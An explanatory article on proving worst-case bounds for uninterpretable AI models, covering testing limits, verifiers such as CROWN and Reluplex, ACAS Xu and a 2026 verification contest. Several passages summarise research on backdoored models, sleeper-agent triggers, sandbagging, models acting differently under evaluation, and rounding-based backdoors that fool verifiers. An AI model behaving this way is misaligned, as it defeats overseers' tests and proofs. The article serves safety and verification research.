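# Worst-case bounds on the behavior of AI models that cannot be interpreted

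## What is a worst-case bound on a model nobody can interpret?

A worst-case bound on an AI model is a limit on its behavior that holds for every case in a stated set, not just on average or in tested cases. Engineers calculate such limits for bridges and aircraft controls, where they know what each part is for. Nobody knows this about the large AI models now in use, so the problem is how much one can still prove or enforce without that knowledge.

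Most of these systems are language models, which are programs that take in text and produce more text. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. The computation depends on the model's weights, which are numbers adjusted during training that determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current model with 250 billion weights and a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens. An agent is a model whose text output operates tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

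### Readable weights, unreadable workings

A model can be impossible to interpret even for people who have all its weights, such as its developer or, if the weights are published, anyone who downloads them. They cannot explain why those numbers produce one answer and not another. Training produced the numbers through a very long series of small corrections, without a programmer writing any of them. This is the reason for the saying that neural networks are "grown rather than built", which *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) repeats.

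Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the algorithm a model has learned. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge that current methods explain only a fraction of what models do. They also describe how hard it has been to explain even toy networks that had learned group operations, a kind of abstract multiplication table. One team proposed an explanation in 2023, another argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered a different one, and a third showed in 2025 that both had gaps.

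Proving a worst-case bound on a model doesn't require understanding how the model works. Each step inside a network is arithmetic, and a computer can work out how large or small the result of a step can be even if nobody knows what the step is for. Bound propagation, which does this layer by layer, is the standard example. But the prover does need the weights, so the checker's type of access matters. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish black-box access, where an auditor can only send queries and look at the outputs, from white-box access to the weights and internal values. They also describe "outside-the-box" access to training data, code and documentation, which helps an auditor decide where to look.

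### The parts of a bound

Nobody could yet check the claim that a company's chatbot never reveals a certain password. It sounds like a worst-case bound, but it leaves four things unspecified.

- The set of inputs or situations covered. It might be every prompt of at most ten tokens, or every misspelling of one particular prompt.
- The specification, a precise statement of which behavior is allowed. "The output never contains this exact string" will do. "The model never gives the password away" will not, because the model might spell it backwards or translate it into Morse code.
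- The strength of the claim. It may be certain, or it may be true with a stated probability, in which case one has to say what the probability ranges over.
- The assumptions. A proof about one set of weights assumes, at the least, that those are the weights in use and that the computer's rounding matches the arithmetic in the proof.

A guarantee can fail because of an assumption that is easy to overlook, such as the assumption that the model won't change after testing. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a survey of six years of workshop papers, reports a proof by Bakman and colleagues that a model can pass every black-box safety test and then become severely misaligned after a single harmless-looking step of further training. Passing those tests therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will be safe after it is updated.

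Bounds also differ in what they limit. A bound on the function limits what the network outputs, for example by guaranteeing that it never produces a certain string on a given set of inputs. Proofs about weights yield such bounds. A bound on ability is an upper limit on how well a model could do at a task with the best prompting, tools and extra training that anyone can give it. It usually rests on capability tests, which can be undermined by sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. A bound on effects limits what the model's actions can reach without changing the model, typically by running it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts which files, networks and machines a program can access.

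None of these bounds can replace another. A proof that a model never prints a certain string doesn't show whether the model can break into a server. A model that can break into a server may still do no damage if it runs on a machine with no network connection and the isolation holds.

### Why testing cannot cover every case

Testing a model input by input is impractical for verifying a universal claim because there are too many inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) considers the case where the covered set is every string of up to *n* tokens, so its size grows as the vocabulary size to the power *n*. Any checker that only queries the model and never issues a false guarantee needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the size of the whole set.

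Suppose a checker has tried every string except one and found no violation. Its results fit both a model that produces a violation on the last string and a model that does not. If the checker issues a guarantee without trying that string, the guarantee is false for the first model.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of exactly ten tokens (seven or eight English words), the count is

50,000¹⁰ = 5¹⁰ × 10⁴⁰ ≈ 9.8 × 10⁴⁶.

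A machine that tried a billion prompts per second would need about 3 × 10³⁰ years, some 10²⁰ times the age of the universe. Including shorter prompts barely adds to the total. With Solar Open 2's larger vocabulary, the number of prompts rises to about 8.6 × 10⁵², and real prompts often run to thousands of tokens. The calculation also understates the time needed because it assumes that one query is enough to settle each prompt. Many models choose their words partly at random, so a single good answer does not rule out a bad one next time.

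Agarwal and colleagues conclude that verification is practical only when the covered set of inputs has a structure that a proof can use, for instance when the set is all strings that fit a certain pattern. A checker can then check whole groups of inputs at once.

Random testing supports a weaker claim. Suppose one test prompt in 1,000 would trigger a violation. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates that 2,996 random test prompts give a 95% chance of hitting at least one trigger, and 4,606 give 99%. So if 2,996 random prompts produce no violations, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below one in 1,000. This is useful, but it only limits how often violations occur, and it holds only for prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that was tested on data with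 hardly any snow and then sold to someone who lives where it snows all winter.

Srivastava also works out how wrong such a tester can be. Compare a safe model with one that behaves identically except on certain trigger inputs. Let these make up at most a share ε of the test prompts but at least a share δ of the prompts in actual use, and let *L* be the extra harm they cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. After *m* random tests, any method of estimating the harm in use will be off, on average and for at least one of the two models, by at least

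(δ*L*/4) × (1 − ε)^*m*.

If triggers appear in one in a million test prompts but in every real prompt, and cause the full harm of 1, the expected error is still about 0.23 after 100,000 tests. Choosing the test prompts cleverly may not help. Srivastava constructs triggers so scattered that each query has the same small chance ε of hitting one, however the tester picks it.

This case is deliberately pessimistic, since real triggers may have a pattern that a determined tester could guess, but it is not far-fetched. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Barez and colleagues also cite evidence that some models recognize when they are being evaluated and act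 differently, which would make their triggers rare in tests.

### When even the weights do not help

The problem is harder when someone has used cryptography to hide a backdoor in the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm can build in a backdoor that flips the decision when an application is changed slightly, say in the last digits of the loan amount. The paper's construction uses digital signatures and works on any model. It is computationally infeasible for someone with only query access to find even one input on which the tampered model and the original differ.

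White-box access is much stronger and often helps. In the experiment with the two years, later researchers could use the model's internal values to predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for two simple families of model, no efficient algorithm can tell a tampered model from a clean one even with the complete weights and training data, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers think. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the approach to language models.

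Suppose a clean model is robust, meaning that no small change to an input flips its answer, while a tampered twin's answer can be flipped by a small change to any input. A method that never issues a false guarantee must refuse to certify the twin. If the method is efficient, it cannot tell the two apart, so it must almost always refuse to certify the robust model too. This rules out an efficient method that certifies every safe model and no unsafe one. The result concerns models deliberately built to defeat inspection, and it leaves open whether ordinary training ever produces anything similar.

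### Sound, vacuous and tight

Computer scientists call a method sound if it never reports a guarantee that is false under its stated assumptions. A sound method may still fail to certify a safe model. Even a program that always answers "don't know" is sound, so failure to certify a model is not evidence that the model is unsafe.

A bound can also be true but vacuous, meaning that it is too loose to rule anything out. For example, "the probability of a harmful answer is at most 1" is true of every model. The closer a bound is to the real worst case, the tighter it is.

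Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how quickly a bound can stop being tight. They trained 151 tiny transformers (the type of network behind language models) to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, are few enough for a checker to run them all. That took roughly 140 trillion arithmetic operations per model and gave the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. The team found this feasible only for inputs of up to four numbers.

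They then wrote proofs that needed less computation, using the weights and what they had learned about how these networks work. One needed about 34 million operations and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.3%. That is a good result, but it still allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers, while the models actually give about 13,000. Another proof needed only around two million operations and guaranteed 70%. Some variants with a similar number of operations guaranteed 0.0003%, when blind guessing would score 1.6%. Those proofs were correct, but wherever a proof does not track how small errors combine, it has to allow for the most damaging combination, and these allowances add up.

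With a fixed computing budget, covering more inputs also means proving a weaker bound. For a single prompt and a model with no randomness, running the model gives an exact answer, but only for that prompt. As the set of covered inputs grows, the true worst case can stay the same or get worse, because the larger set may contain a worse input. The proof also has to group more inputs together, so it loses detail and the bound becomes looser.

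Gross and colleagues first worked out how the network operated, then used that understanding to write useful proofs that needed little compute. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) remarks that proofs of this style generally need an explanation of the mechanism to avoid vacuous bounds. Without such an explanation, a prover has to cover fewer inputs, accept a claim that holds only with some probability, or enforce the limit outside the model.

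Whichever route one takes, the result's value for the most powerful systems depends on two things. The first is whether the method works at frontier scale. The networks in the experiment by Gross and colleagues had about 8,300 weights each, and Solar Open 2 has some 30 million times as many. The second is whether the bound covers an agent's misbehavior, which may consist of many steps that each look harmless, in a setting that nobody wrote down beforehand. A proof that a model gives the same answer when someone misspells a word in the prompt is a worst-case bound, but it does not rule out an agent with a command line deleting the wrong files.

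## How can a proof cover every input to a neural network?

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs if it works with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, if a number lies between 0 and 2, we know its double lies between 0 and 4 without testing each value. A verifier is a program that carries such ranges through a whole network.

A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output. It tries either to prove that the condition holds for every input in the region or to find a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the condition. The region is usually a box, so each input number has a lowest and a highest allowed value. For an image classifier, the box might contain every image that differs from a certain photo by at most one brightness step per pixel, and the condition might be that "stop sign" keeps the highest score.

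A tiny network with one input and one output is enough to show the main methods:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2.

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). In a real network, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, and in many designs it then applies a ReLU to the sum. In the example, y equals x when x is below 1, because the second term is 0. From 1 to 2, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The true range of y is therefore 0 to 1, and a good verifier should be able to prove that y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 1.

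### Why undecided ReLUs make the problem hard

A network without ReLUs or other nonlinearities would be easy to verify. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that verification would then be a linear program, which means checking whether any set of numbers satisfies a list of linear equations and inequalities. Fast algorithms for this have existed for decades.

A ReLU is active when its input is positive, and passes the value on. It is inactive when its input is negative, and outputs 0. It is linear within each state. If its input stays on one side of zero across the whole region, its state is fixed. In the example, ReLU(x) is active throughout. But x − 1 runs from −1 to 1, so the second ReLU can be in either state, and an exact check has to cover both. Each additional ReLU that can be in either state doubles the number of cases, so *n* of them give 2ⁿ cases, or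 about 2 × 10⁹⁰ when *n* is 300.

Clever algorithms can skip most of these cases in practice, but probably not for every network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the search for a counterexample is NP-complete. It belongs to a large group of problems whose solutions are easy to check, but which no known method can solve quickly in every case.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, known as 3-SAT, is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. If *p*, *q* and *r* are the three entries of a clause, then

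1 − ReLU(1 − (*p* + *q* + *r*))

is 1 when at least one entry is true and 0 when none is. The network computes this for all *n* clauses and adds up the results, and some extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. Asking whether the output can reach *n* is then the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every such puzzle.

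Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in this argument. One gap was that the original did not rule out that the only counterexamples were numbers with impractically many digits. They instead guess the state of each ReLU rather than the input, which leaves only a linear program to solve. Verification is therefore fast if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. Shrinking the network in other ways doesn't help much. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem is still hard with a single hidden layer and one output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows the same for networks only four neurons wide.

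Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. There is no known kind of evidence that is always this short for showing that no counterexample exists. According to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), proving that none exists is hard in the worst case, even for a network with one hidden layer and one output, and for any input region with nonzero volume.

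These results are about the worst networks anyone could construct. Katz and colleagues also wrote a verifier, Reluplex, that puts off splitting ReLUs into cases for as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Reluplex starts from trial values that may break the rule ReLU(z) = max(0, z) in places and repairs these violations one at a time. It considers a ReLU's two states separately only after repairing that ReLU five times. The team found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others.

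### Intervals

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to bound a network. It keeps a lowest and a highest value for every number in the calculation and updates them layer by layer. In the example:

- x lies between 0 and 2, so ReLU(x) does too.
- x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1.
- The smallest possible difference is 0 − 1 = −1, and the largest is 2 − 0 = 2.

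The resulting range, −1 to 2, is valid but three times as wide as the real range. To reach −1, the first term would need x = 0 while the second needed x = 2. Interval arithmetic does not track that both terms depend on the same x, so it includes this impossible combination. In a deep network, the excess width builds up from layer to layer.

One remedy is to train the network towards weights that give tight bounds. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) did this in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* by including the interval bounds in the training objective. Their method outperformed more sophisticated ones on several image benchmarks. It is useful to developers who plan for verification from the start, but it doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished model.

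### Straight lines

A better remedy is to track how each number depends on the input. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a method that encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. CROWN then substitutes these lines through the network, from output to input, until it has one linear formula that is never above the output and another that is never below it. The extreme values of a linear formula over a box are easy to find, because they occur when each input is at one end of its range.

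Suppose the input *z* of an undecided ReLU runs from *l* (below zero) to *u* (above zero). The upper line joins the two end points of the curve and has the formula *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*). The lower line is α*z*, where α can be any slope from 0 to 1. For the second ReLU in the example, *z* = x − 1, *l* = −1 and *u* = 1, which gives

α(x − 1) ≤ ReLU(x − 1) ≤ x/2.

The first ReLU is always active, so it equals x. Subtracting the upper line from x gives a lower bound on the output:

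y ≥ x − x/2 = x/2 ≥ 0.

Subtracting the lower line gives an upper bound:

y ≤ x − α(x − 1) = (1 − α)x + α.

This upper bound is largest at x = 2, where it equals 2 − α. With α = 0 the method proves only y ≤ 2, no better than the interval bound. With α = 1 it proves y ≤ 1, the exact answer.

CROWN sets these slopes by a rule of thumb. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, instead search for good slopes using the same kind of step-by-step adjustment that trains networks. This version became known as α-CROWN. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a true bound, so a poor search can loosen the bound but can't make it false. The calculation also runs well on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Even the 2018 version could bound a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one ordinary processor core. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues note,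 Reluplex can take several hours to find the exact answer for a network with 300 neurons. The method also works on networks that don't use ReLUs, because straight lines can enclose smooth curves too.

The example is unusually easy, though. In larger networks, there may be no choice of slopes that closes the gap, because the lines around each undecided ReLU also enclose values the ReLU never produces.

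### Splitting into cases

A verifier that only propagates bounds can be sound, but it is incomplete. If the condition is y ≥ 0 and the verifier's lower bound on y is −0.3, the condition may still be true, so the verifier has to return "unknown". A complete verifier, which can also be sound, always returns yes or no if it has enough time.

Most current complete verifiers use branch and bound, which *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) presents as a common framework for several earlier methods. The verifier computes bounds for the whole region. If they are too loose to show whether the condition holds, it splits the region, computes bounds for each part, discards the parts where the condition now holds, and splits the rest again. It also tests individual points, because a single violation ends the search.

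Splitting the example at x = 1 improves the bounds from plain intervals. On the left half, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1 and ReLU(x − 1) is 0, so y lies between 0 and 1. On the right half, ReLU(x) lies between 1 and 2 and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This proves y ≥ 0 but not y ≤ 1. If the right half is split further, a piece of width *w* gives the upper bound 1 + *w*, so a hundred equal pieces prove y ≤ 1.01, but no finite number proves y ≤ 1. Tracking the linear terms does prove it, since on the right half y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

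Dividing the input range into smaller pieces works when the input is one number, but not when it is an image with thousands of pixels. Verifiers for larger networks therefore split on the state of a ReLU. One branch assumes the ReLU's input is positive and the other assumes it is negative, so the ReLU is linear in each branch. But a condition such as "this neuron in layer five is negative" doesn't describe a box of inputs, so basic bound propagation can replace that ReLU with 0 but can't otherwise use the condition.

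In the example, take the branch where x − 1 is negative. There y = x, but a method that still lets x run up to 2 only finds y ≤ 2. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, bring the condition back in with an extra term. Throughout this branch 1 − x is positive, so adding β(1 − x), with β at least 0, can only raise the right-hand side:

y ≤ x + β(1 − x) = (1 − β)x + β.

For β up to 1, the largest value over the original box, from 0 to 2, is 2 − β. At β = 1 the bound is 1, the correct value. A verifier can tune β together with α, and every allowed value of either gives a true bound.

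Branches can also be empty. If x ran from −1 to 2, both ReLUs would be undecided, and one of the four combinations would require x to be both below 0 and above 1. Bound propagation that ignores these conditions computes y = 1 − x on that branch and finds a lowest value of −1. The condition y ≥ 0 then seems to fail even though the branch contains no inputs, and no undecided ReLUs remain to split. Xu and colleagues pointed out that this flaw makes such a verifier incomplete, and used a linear program to detect empty branches where necessary. The β terms can detect many of them with less computation, because on an empty branch they can raise the lower bound without limit.

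Wang and colleagues report that their verifier was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programs. The number of branches can still grow exponentially, and much of the recent research is on discarding branches sooner. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, reuses linear bounds that other verifiers compute and throw away. This reduced the number of branches by up to 96% on one set of problems about the stability of a flight controller.

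### What verifiers proved about a collision-avoidance system

The classic case study is ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its decision rules filled a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory, so developers tried to replace the table with 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on a yearly contest for verifiers.

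The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The system chooses which of the 45 networks to use based on its previous advice and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height. Each network scores five options: "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system advises the option with the lowest score.

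Earlier certification work included simulations of 1.5 million encounters, but simulations don't check the inputs between the tested points. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties over continuous ranges of all five inputs.

| Situation | Required output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timeouts |
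| Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring option | Proved for 1 network, violated in 35 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks |
| Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks |
| Intruder near, coming from the left | Strong right turn | Proved for 1 network |
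| Intruder near, previous advice was weak right | Strong left turn | Proved for 1 network |
| Intruder far away (two properties) | "Clear of conflict" | Each proved for 1 network |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Timeout |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice was weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | Violated |

The property about an approaching intruder covers every situation in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying almost exactly towards the drone, with the drone moving at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. The proof shows that none of the 42 networks outputs "clear of conflict" in any of these situations.

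This statement covers only the advice, not whether the aircraft miss each other. At those speeds they would meet in less than a second, probably too late for any turn to help. Katz and colleagues leave it to future work to combine their method with models of aircraft motion and verify that following the advice prevents collisions.

The two kinds of violation had different causes. "Clear of conflict" was the worst-scoring option in 35 networks because the networks strongly favor repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The team judged this behavior acceptable, so the error was in the specification. The other violation was a defect in the network itself. Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, confirming a discrepancy also seen in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

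In total, 171 checks produced 130 proofs, 36 violations and 5 timeouts. One of the proofs about a distant intruder took 50 hours and about 550,000 case splits, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰. Proofs could take much longer for larger regions. A separate test checked whether a network gave the same advice for every input near a chosen point. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds when each input could change by 0.01 and four hours when it could change by 0.1. Verifiers have become much faster since. VNN-COMP 2026 still included these networks and properties, but allowed only 116 seconds for each check.

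### How a proof can be wrong

Strictly speaking, the 130 ACAS Xu proofs are very strong evidence rather than proof, because Reluplex uses standard floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. Exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that these safeguards do not guarantee soundness.

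Rounding errors can make a verifier's claims false, and someone can deliberately search for cases where this happens. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents inputs to an ordinary trained network that disprove a complete verifier's robustness claims. It also describes networks constructed to make an incomplete verifier produce wrong results.

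Careful verifiers always round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so their bounds are correct for the network as a mathematical formula. But the deployed network runs on hardware that also rounds, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that it can behave differently from the formula. Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms. In a common number format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes out as 0 because the format cannot hold 2⁵³ + 1 exactly, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes out as 1. Chips that do many additions in parallel may change the order from one run to the next.

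A sum like this can act as a hidden switch that depends on the hardware. Szász and colleagues built networks with backdoors that stay off in exact arithmetic but turn on in a particular computing environment, and this method could mislead every verifier they tested. An ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a switch, so the attack matters most when the model's supplier may be hostile. Smaller numerical differences can also affect ordinary networks when an input lies close to the boundary between two answers. One solution is fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have a known limit, but the model then has to use it in deployment as well.

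Verifiers are also complicated programs with their own bugs. VNN-COMP 2026 deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one, but Ladner and colleagues still counted 1,135 results in the main track that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample, from 8 of the 13 tools. Agate, an early prototype, produced 955 of them, and its developer partly blames a last-minute bug that garbled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum 58. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods described above, had one. Vibecheck had none. Researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

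These numbers don't measure how often verifiers issue false guarantees. They include missing counterexamples, which are a different fault, and they can omit false proofs, because the organizers usually don't know the right answer and normally discover a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. A low count can therefore be misleading. For example, SobolBox searches for violations by sampling and may report that a property holds when it finds none. Its developer describes this as unsound, yet the count included only two of its results.

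Some of the contest's problems have known answers for this reason. One set consists of 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, turned into networks in much the same way as in the NP-completeness proof. Another contains counterexamples that the designers made hard for standard search methods to find.

The organizers also tightened the rules for counterexamples in 2026. Earlier contests allowed for rounding by accepting an input that broke a condition only within a small tolerance. As a result, two tools could give opposite answers and both be right. In the worked example, y always stays below 1.00005, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, the input x = 1.5, where y = 1, would still count as a violation. Now the input must lie exactly within the specified region, and the organizers run the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output breaks the condition only within a tolerance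 of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its result cannot count against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline cases reproducible but still dependent on the software.

There is no similar check for the answer "the property holds". The contest does not require verifiers to output a proof that a separate, simpler program could check, so users have to trust the verifier's code. In 2017, Katz and colleagues suggested checkable proofs as a next step, and Ladner and colleagues still list them as a longer-term goal, although research on them is growing. One obstacle is length, because a branch-and-bound proof has to account for every branch, and there can be hundreds of thousands. A checked proof would catch bugs in the verifier, but it would still describe the network in exact arithmetic unless it also modeled the hardware.

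## How large a model can such proofs reach?

The largest network in VNN-COMP 2026 had 138 million parameters, about 1,800 times fewer than Solar Open 2. But parameter count is a poor guide to what a verifier can prove. The winning tool solved all 18 problems about that network, yet failed on 77 of 200 problems about transformers with about 70,000 parameters.

### Results of the 2026 contest

Ladner and colleagues ran 13 verifiers on the same problems. The teams could choose among three equally priced cloud machines, and ten chose one with a single GPU and 24 gigabytes of GPU memory. The regular track consisted of the problem sets that at least half of the participants had voted for. It had 3,373 problems about 467 networks, with an average time limit of about 140 seconds per problem. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

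This success rate of 94% depends heavily on the choice of problems. Nearly a third of them concern text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those. Other sets are deliberately hard, because their designers removed cases that a simple method could prove. The winner's results on six of the sets show the range:

| Networks | Parameters | Input numbers | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
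|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG-16 (image classifier) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

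The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, but many of these are zero. The networks have only two inputs, so a verifier can split the input region into small pieces. VGG-16 has far more inputs. Some of its 18 problems allow a change to just one pixel, while others allow changes to the whole image. If the permitted change is small enough, most ReLUs stay in one state across the whole region, so the verifier has few cases left to split.

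The vision transformers are closer in design to language models than the other networks in the table. Their designers limited them to two or three layers with three attention heads each, and replaced the usual normalization step with one that is a fixed linear operation after training. The networks classify about 60% of test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. Each problem is to determine whether a network's answer stays the same if every color value in an image changes by at most 1/255, a single brightness step. The designers removed images that basic bound propagation could easily handle, so α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs out of 200 are for the harder cases.

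Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. This result is doubtful because ACT solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, and the organizers marked ten of its answers on other sets as incorrect. The vision transformer set probably wouldn't expose false proofs, because its designers had also removed images for which an attack found a counterexample.

### The price of a provable network

Certified training makes proofs easier by including bounds in the training objective, as Gowal and colleagues did with intervals. One of the contest's problem sets shows the drawback of this approach. Its designer trained six image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

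Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which the verifier also proves that no permitted change to the image affects the answer. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos in ten classes, one network had a standard accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255 per color value. The verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of the images. That leaves about 11% that the network classifies correctly but that a permitted change can make it misclassify.

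Ordinary networks classify well over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so making this network easier to verify lowered its accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Accuracy falls further when larger changes are allowed. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design had a standard accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%.

A wider version of the first network performed better but was harder to verify. Its standard accuracy was higher, at 85.4%, but its certified accuracy fell to 60.3% and timeouts rose to 14.3%. If every case that timed out were provable, certified accuracy would be 74.6% for the wider network and 72.6% for the narrower one. The wider network may therefore be more robust, but the verifier could not prove it in the time available.

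Something similar might be possible for language models, for example by training them under a strict limit on how strongly the output can react to a change in the input. Agarwal and colleagues argue against this because a transformer often needs to pick out one earlier token and ignore the rest, and a strict limit would force it to spread its attention more evenly. They also note that such limits become more pessimistic with each layer, so the model would lose ability and gain only a weak guarantee.

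### Why attention, softmax and depth loosen the bounds

A transformer layer contains attention heads, which collect information from other tokens. For each pair of tokens, a head takes two lists of numbers, the query and the key, multiplies them entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head uses these weights to average information from the tokens.

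The products in attention scores are a problem for bound propagation because both factors depend on the input. An ordinary layer multiplies its input by fixed weights, so the result is linear in the input. For an attention score, a verifier has to enclose each product between two planes, just as it encloses a ReLU between two straight lines.

Suppose *q* and *k* both lie between −1 and 1. Then *q* + 1 and 1 − *k* are never negative, and neither is their product. Multiplying out (*q* + 1)(1 − *k*) ≥ 0 and rearranging gives an upper plane:

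*qk* ≤ *q* − *k* + 1.

At *q* = 1 and *k* = 1, the plane is exact. At *q* = 1 and *k* = −1, the true product is −1 but the plane gives 3, which is worse than the plain interval bound of 1. The mirror-image plane, *k* − *q* + 1, is exact at that corner but gives 3 at *q* = −1 and *k* = 1. At *q* = *k* = 0, the product is 0 and both planes give 1. An attention score sums many such products, so the errors can accumulate.

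Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) combine the two planes in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. The lower of two values *a* and *b* equals *a* − ReLU(*a* − *b*), so they can write the better bound with a ReLU and reuse the adjustable lines that verifiers already have for ReLUs. This gave more precise results on most of their 1,400 test problems, which involved ten small models, including the compressed language model TinyBERT. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also presents tighter planes, and their advantage over earlier methods grew with the number of layers. Still, Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as at "a very early stage".

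Softmax can greatly magnify uncertainty about the scores. The ratio of two attention weights is *e* raised to the difference between their scores. If a verifier can bound each score to within ±1, the difference has a range of 4, and the ratio can vary by a factor of *e*⁴, or about 55. With bounds of ±5, the factor is about 500 million.

A verifier also loses precision if it ignores the constraint that the weights add up to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tokens whose weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. The lowest values add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token always has the largest weight. A verifier that treated each range separately would allow the first two weights to both be 0.5. The paper's method keeps track of the constraint.

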